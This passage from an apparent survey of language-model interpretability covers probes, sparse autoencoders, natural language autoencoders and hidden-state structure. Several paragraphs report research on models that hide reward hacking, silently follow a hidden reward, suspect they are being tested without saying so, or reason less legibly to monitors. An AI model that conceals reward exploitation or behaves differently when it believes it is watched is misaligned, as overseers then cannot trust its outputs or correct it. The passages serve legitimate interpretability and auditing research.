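Fedzechkina and colleagues also report that the scores for "Yes" and "No" alone are enough to reliably identify how a picture was corrupted. But for the computer-generated scenes, the probe identified the type of noise only 37% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, against 33% by guessing, and about half the time in the other two models.

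The main concern is privacy. Several commercial services show users the 20 highest scores, which were enough to predict many properties better than guessing would. In two tests of how many queries such an attack would need, 100 were enough to do better than chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, as the ablation experiments on Sudoku networks and written reasoning made clear. The probe may not even be detecting the property it was trained to detect. Photographs with a table usually contain a chair as well, so a probe for chairs could work by detecting tables. A probe also can't reveal anything the researcher didn't think to label.

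### Features without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, needs no labels. An SAE for a single layer computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z contains the feature strengths, σ sets most of them to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. The best-known example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

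Many SAEs also contain features that are active on 10 to 50% of all tokens, which makes them hard to name. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these dense features are a by-product of SAE training. The team took an SAE for layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the hidden states, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense features, the new SAE should have developed its own, but it had very few. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE did develop dense features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the hidden states.

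Many of the SAE features came in pairs pointing in almost opposite directions. A feature can't have a negative strength, so the SAE needs two features to cover both directions along one line. Counting features can therefore overstate how many separate things a model represents.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six types:

| Type | What the direction tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
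| Context-binding | Which of the text's current topics is active |
| Nullspace | Parts of the hidden state that barely affect any token's score |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | The current token's part of speech |
| PCA | The directions in which hidden states vary most |

A lens would clearly show the alphabet features. Of the 100 tokens that one of them affected most, 98 began with R. A lens would not clearly show position features, which are common in the early layers, because no word means "twelve tokens since the last full stop".

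Context-binding features can change meaning from one text to the next. In one passage, a feature in layer 12 was active during facts about a casino, and its opposite was active where the text turned to the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers pushed the hidden state along such a direction, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that the direction had marked in that passage. Another language model then compared the continuations with examples of each feature. For the pairs that worked best, 2 to 5% of cases were unclear when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

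Naming the feature "casinos" based on the first passage would be misleading in the second. The direction may act as a placeholder for whatever the text is currently about, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to name.

### Directions that set confidence

The nullspace features line up with the weakest singular directions of the unembedding. Reading them as words is misleading because they mostly promote tokens that rarely appeared in training. They act mainly through the final normalization, as do the GPT-2 neurons that make a prediction less confident by lengthening the hidden state.

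Suppose latent space has three dimensions, token A has direction (1, 0, 0), token B has direction (0, 1, 0), and the final normalization scales every hidden state to a length of 3. The state (3, 0, 0) already has that length, so A scores 3, B scores 0, and A gets a probability of 95%. A layer then adds 4 to the third coordinate, where both token directions are 0. The new state, (3, 0, 4), has a length of 5, so normalization shrinks it to (1.8, 0, 2.4). A is still the top prediction, but its score drops to 1.8 and its probability to 86%.

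Fewer than one in 200 of the SAE's features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B had a substantial part of their input weights in the ten weakest directions. Three-quarters of those features were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense features at that layer. Removing one pair of them from the hidden state made the model more confident, lowering the entropy of its predictions. The effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the normalization's scale fixed. In the example, fixing the scale would leave A's score at 3 whatever the third coordinate was.

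This is good evidence that the model uses the pair to regulate confidence. Some other nullspace features hardly changed the entropy, so they must represent something else. Sun and colleagues suggest they may be related to the attention that many heads give to the first position.

### Do the weak directions hold "reasoning"?

*HARP* splits latent space into a semantic part and a reasoning part, and uses the reasoning part to detect false answers. It trains a small network on that part of the final hidden state (the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions), using answers labelled true or false. On trivia questions, the network scored Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's false answers above its correct ones in 92.8% of pairs, compared with 85.3% for the best competing method. Part of this advantage comes from the labels, since the competing methods don't learn from labelled answers.

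The weak directions seem to contain useful information about errors. On another set of questions, the method scored 84.0% with roughly the weakest 5% of directions, 67.6% with random directions, and 62.9% with the same number of unprojected features. But *HARP* doesn't report a comparison with the full hidden state, so the semantic part could be just as informative.

The label "reasoning" depends on a series of assumptions, the first of which is that the weak directions don't affect the output. *HARP* tested this by removing these directions and found that the generated tokens still ranked near the top. But a token can drop from first place and still rank near the top, as Xu's experiments showed.

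Even if these directions had no effect on the output, that wouldn't show that they contain reasoning. The unembedding can only separate directions by the strength of their direct effect on the logits. There is better evidence that some of the weak directions carry a confidence signal, which would also help to detect false answers because models tend to have less confidence in them. Researchers could test whether the detector relies on this signal by removing the confidence-regulating directions and retraining it.

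Looking for reasoning in the final hidden state is also a problem because only the final normalization and the unembedding use that state. No layer comes after it, and attention at later positions uses the states that entered each layer. Any information in it that the unembedding doesn't use can be a trace of earlier reasoning, but the model can't use it for further reasoning.

*HARP* also argues that hidden states lie mostly in the semantic part in early layers and shift towards the reasoning part in late ones. It measured this by reducing the hidden states at each layer to the single direction they most have in common. Because many different texts share that direction, it is unlikely to reveal much about the reasoning specific to any one of them.

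The shuffling experiments by Kuleshova and colleagues support part of the idea, but they also suggest the model's internal computation isn't confined to the weak directions. "Strongly read" and "weakly read" would be more accurate names for the two parts.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a hidden state into a short text and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers don't know what the hidden state encodes, so they can't check the description directly and instead test whether it contains enough information to reconstruct the hidden state.

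Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives the hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description t. The reconstructor R, which has only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from, reads t and produces a vector. Training minimizes

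$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(t)\|^2\big], \qquad t \sim V(h)$$

where h is the hidden state scaled to a length of one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so both were first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to a given position, when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" there. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, and further training raised the figure to between 60 and 80%. J-space accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance in Sonnet 4.5, so sentences seem able to express much that a few word directions can't. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the reconstructor is itself a language model and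 can recompute part of the hidden state from a description that merely summarizes the input.

Sentences can also express how concepts are related. In one experiment, the system prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The NLA's descriptions showed which kind of number was rewarded, which a list such as "even", "odd" and "reward" wouldn't. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. This is more convincing than a similar experiment in which replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the rhyme in a poem, because here the edit didn't name the answer it produced. The model's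 original behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also led researchers to explanations they had not thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language. They would have had to guess the problem before building a probe for it.

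### A plausible description can be wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

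These checks only cover claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the text. They can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the hidden state doesn't contain. Even an accurate description may describe information that the model doesn't use for its answer.

It could also hide information in odd wording that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

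An auditing test shows the risk of inference most clearly. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the cause of its behavior without access to the training data. An SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help, because it had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. However, the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of that knowledge may have come from the verbalizer rather than the hidden state. An NLA for a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not their common cause, which suggests that the hidden state mattered too.

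The researchers also used NLAs to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't write that it did. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic never raised it.

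So the descriptions probably track a real difference in the hidden states. But a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did, because a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the suspicion appeared.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

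Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now considers this work more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only its text may therefore miss more of what leads to an answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, with fewer safeguards against misuse. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

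*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that interpretability tools indicated the earlier Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, although it had written nothing about this in its scratchpad.

NLAs are the most readable method, but the computation they require limits how widely researchers can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. Linear probes and SAEs require little enough computation that they might run on every token, but someone still has to decide what a probe should detect.

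## Is one position's vector enough, or is the whole sequence needed?

A single hidden state can in principle identify the whole text before it, and can sometimes be used to predict several of the tokens that follow. But attention also lets the model use the vectors at earlier positions, and a fact it needs may stay at one of those positions until a late layer, or never move.

### What later positions can use

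For models that encode position by rotation, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write the key and value that an attention head uses from position j as

$$k_{l,j} = R_j\, W_K\, \text{Norm}(h_{l,j}), \qquad v_{l,j} = W_V\, \text{Norm}(h_{l,j})$$

Here $h_{l,j}$ is the hidden state that enters layer l at position j, and $R_j$ is the rotation for that position. Keys and values therefore contain no information that the hidden state lacks. A key–value cache stores them only to avoid recomputing them for every new token. When Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache in six small models, the tokens were identical.

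The cache is large because it covers every position at every layer. *BellowsKV* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that it takes up 16.8 GB for Llama-3.1-8B and a text of 131,000 tokens, slightly more than the model itself. That is about 128 kilobytes per token, or 16 times the size of one hidden state. The paper also found that the hidden states of neighbouring layers are similar, with cosines of up to 0.87, but their keys are almost unrelated, with cosines near zero, and so are their values, because each layer multiplies its input by different matrices. Much of the cache is therefore redundant, though comparing keys wouldn't show it. Zhang and Chen computed compressed vectors from the hidden states of four neighbouring layers together, which made the cache about 14 times smaller and kept 97 to 98% of the accuracy.

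The sequence state at any one layer fixes the next-token prediction, because the remaining layers have no other input. Qasim and colleagues checked this in a 30-layer model by replacing the hidden states at one layer for "What language is spoken in France?" with those for "What is the capital of Australia?" Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australian question. The architecture guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the code is correct.

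Predicting further tokens requires more than the hidden states at all positions in one layer. Each new token passes through the network from the first layer up, attending to the keys and values of each layer in turn. The hidden states after layer 20 don't directly supply the keys and values of the earlier layers, so the model's working state is spread across layers as well as positions.

### A fact that arrives late

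Suppose a model has to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright". The second line could end in "night". Let each hidden state have two coordinates. The first is 1 for words that rhyme with "fright" and −1 for words that rhyme with "fear", and the second marks a line break. Only layer 3 has a head that attends from the line break to the last word of the first line. The head puts 90% of its attention weight on that word and copies the first coordinate.

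| After layer | State at "fright" | State at the line break | State at the line break if the word had been "fear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 1) | (−0.9, 1) |

Through layer 2, the state at the line break is the same for both words, so no lens or probe could find the rhyme there. Replacing the state at "fright" after layer 2 changes what the line break receives. Replacing it after layer 3 does not, although positions in the second line can still attend to "fright" directly.

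In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a transfer like this in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. They replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how many second lines followed the new rhyme. Replacing the state at the rhyme word worked well in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break then began to work, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry most of the information. Replacing only what these heads moved from the rhyme word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90% across the five pairs of prompts tested.

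### Almost every text has its own vector

In the example, two texts had exactly the same state at the line break. This should practically never happen in a real model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely have different final hidden states at their last positions. A map is called injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

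The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' last states as a function of the model's weights. Attention, normalization and the usual smooth activation functions make this function real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. It can't be zero everywhere, because some choices of weights make a head attend almost entirely to the first token where the texts differ. Random starting weights therefore give the two texts different last states. Gradient descent changes the distribution of possible weights, but it can't give such a set positive probability, so the last states remain different during training.

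Nikolaou and colleagues searched for counterexamples by comparing the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states. Some of these texts must therefore share a vector, though most of them would be gibberish and nobody is likely to come across a pair.

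Recovering a text is also harder than showing that its vector is unique, and recovery from the last vector alone remains possible only in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues' method needs the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the hidden state there, then does the same at each later position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method that also needs the hidden states at all positions, and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

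### Looking ahead from one vector

A hidden state can also contain information about text the model has yet to write. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun et al., 2023) inserted GPT-J's hidden state from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt, optimized to bring out such information, and checked whether the model would continue with "New York City". Given the first new token, the model predicted the second correctly more than 48% of the time when the state came from a middle layer, compared with 20.1% for a guess based only on the preceding token. The test covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

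This foresight usually fades quickly. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's linear probes did no better eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar decline in written reasoning, except on tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern. Forecasts are stronger where the current choice depends on a later word. For example, a model needs information about the next word to choose between "a" and "an". At that point, a probe in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) ranked the following word among its top five guesses about 90% of the time in late layers.

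Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer a theory of what a model should keep. Suppose a hidden process generates the text by moving between a few states. An ideal observer can't see the current state, but can assign it probabilities, η, and update them after each token x:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

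The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing x while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The vector η is the observer's belief state.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees two digits can be in these situations:

| Digits seen | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
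|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random digit | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |

Both situations call for the same next-token prediction, but a model that treated them as identical would do worse one digit later.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes. For the first, the belief states form a fractal, and a linear map from the final 64-dimensional hidden state closely reproduced the fractal. The second process produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on both, and many of its belief states share a next-token prediction. No single layer contained the full pattern of these belief states in linear form, but all the layers at one position together did. A map from all layers has more inputs, so it should fit somewhat better anyway. But the result is also consistent with the architecture, since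 later positions can attend to information at any layer, even if the last layer no longer contains it.

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the models used the belief states. A transformer can't update a belief one token at a time within a layer, because attention combines all earlier positions in parallel. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), this constraint affects the shape of the intermediate representations.

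One vector can also represent how the parts of a sentence fit together. A plain sum of word vectors would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that they could closely approximate language models' vectors with

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ stands for a word, $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to make "clever" describe the object, the network behaved as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

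### Recoverable does not mean used

Injectivity guarantees little about what a model can do with a vector. A checksum also differs from one file to the next, but nobody can answer questions about a file from its checksum. Softmax gives every earlier position a positive weight, so at least a trace of each token reaches the last position in the first layer, though it may be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-position vectors were only 0.001 apart after the first layer, and later layers may hardly respond to such a difference. Injectivity is therefore compatible with token erasure, in which linear probes can no longer identify a name's tokens from the vector at its last token.

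Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can't be caused by missing information. That may be true, but the failure can still show that the information isn't in a form that a simple component, such as an attention head, could easily use.

The couplets show the opposite case, in which a probe succeeds and the model seems to rely on something else. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. They then replaced the states of all layers at one position:

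| Model | New rhyme after replacement at the rhyme word | New rhyme after replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In all but the first of these models, the second line seems to get its rhyme by attending to the rhyme word. The line break may contain the rhyme only because it attended to that word too. The line break's copy of the rhyme could still serve as a backup, since replacing it leaves the original word available.

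### Information that stays at other positions

Some information collects at positions that seem unimportant, such as punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set hidden states to zero at chosen positions. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the states at the full stops and question mark, and collapsed when they zeroed only those states. This was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. The question mark is the last token of these prompts, so we would expect it to matter in late layers if the model answers from there.

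They also replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another text and asked a question about that other text. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this worked best at layer 4, which is also where replacing the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect. The sentence's content therefore seems to move to its full stop over the first few layers. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report that deleting articles, commas and other minor tokens lowered scores on two benchmarks, even when those tokens were irrelevant to the answer. The deletions also make the text less natural, which could explain part of the drop.

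Other information stays at the token of the thing it describes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which objects go into and out of boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, changing the information that an object had been removed worked at the object's token, wherever in the text the removal took place, but had no effect at the box's label.

How much a position receives from another also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose an attention head at the last position gives a score of 2 to a position with the needed fact and a score of 0 to one other position. Softmax turns these into weights of 88% and 12%. If the text contains a third position that also scores 2, the weight on the fact falls to 47%. The head then brings in only about half as much of the fact, even though the vectors entering the layer at the fact's position and the last position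 are the same as before.

### Treating each position separately

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tests how much a model depends on a layer's ability to combine positions. It approximates each layer with maps that take only one position's hidden state as input. For a given hidden state, Yoo found the 64 most similar ones in a large sample and fitted a linear map from those states to the corresponding states one layer later. Yoo then replaced the real next state with the map's output, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the predictions changed.

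The fitted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. Where the fit was worse, the predictions usually changed more. The rank correlation between fit error and change in predictions was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

Yoo warns against treating the misfit as the part of the computation that needs other positions. Where the linear maps fitted worst, replacing them with small neural networks that also saw only one position cut the average change in output by about two-thirds. Much of that change had therefore come from forcing a nonlinear update into a linear form. The maps can also capture some of what attention does, because similar hidden states often come from similar contexts and receive similar information from other positions. Larger errors of any kind also tend to change the output more, so the correlation would be more informative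 alongside a test with random errors of the same size.

### Models that carry a state forward

State-space models such as Mamba have no key–value cache. Each layer instead carries a recurrent state of fixed size from one token to the next:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at position t, $s_t$ is the recurrent state, and $y_t$ is what the layer computes from both. Mamba also has a residual stream, so there are two places to look for information at each position, the residual stream and the recurrent state. The recurrent state has to compress what the model will need from the text, however long the text is, whereas a transformer's cache grows with the text.

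Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built Jacobian lenses for both places. They scored the lenses from 0 to 1 on how highly they ranked known intermediate concepts. These are some of the results for Mamba-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
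| Arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Correcting typos | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rhymes in poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

One prompt is a question about the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. At layer 28, the recurrent state's lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border" and returned at the end. But the recurrent state doesn't always keep what appears in the residual stream. In a question about the emerald, the birthstone for May, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end, while the recurrent state's lens never ranked it in the top 100.

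After a list of 80 words, the lens for the recurrent state showed about seven earlier words in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In the transformer Pythia, the residual stream showed about two. Pythia can also attend to the earlier words at their own positions, so the lower count doesn't mean it retains less of the list.

Editing the recurrent state worked less well than reading it. When Wang and Reid replaced an unstated intermediate concept, the models often output the new concept's name instead of using the concept to answer. For example, after a switch from Einstein to Newton, a model asked for a first name would output "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, one editing method produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 cases when applied to the recurrent state alone, but in none when also applied to the residual stream.

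### Where to probe, patch or average

The right position for a probe depends on the question. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, probed the first generated token to find the length a model had planned, and the last to find its count of what it had written. For a fact stated earlier in the text, it helps to train one probe where the fact is complete, such as the last token of a name, and another where the model answers. The layer at which the second probe first works shows when the information has arrived at that position in a readable form.

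Patching needs a similar search over positions and layers. In Gemma-3-27B, testing only the line break at layers before 28 would suggest that the model hadn't chosen a rhyme, while testing only the rhyme word at layers after 35 would suggest that the rhyme no longer mattered. Replacing the whole sequence state avoids both mistakes, but it always transfers the entire answer, so it can't show where the information is. The first half of the layers is usually a better place to start when trying to affect later tokens, because patching late layers had little effect on them in most models tested.

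An average over positions suits properties of the whole text, such as its topic, but it loses which information came from which position. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the same in either order. Many models also have a very long, nearly constant vector at the first position, which can dominate the average. In the earlier example with ten positions, it would contribute a vector of length 100 to the average and each of the others only 5. Leaving out the first position, or scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging, prevents this.
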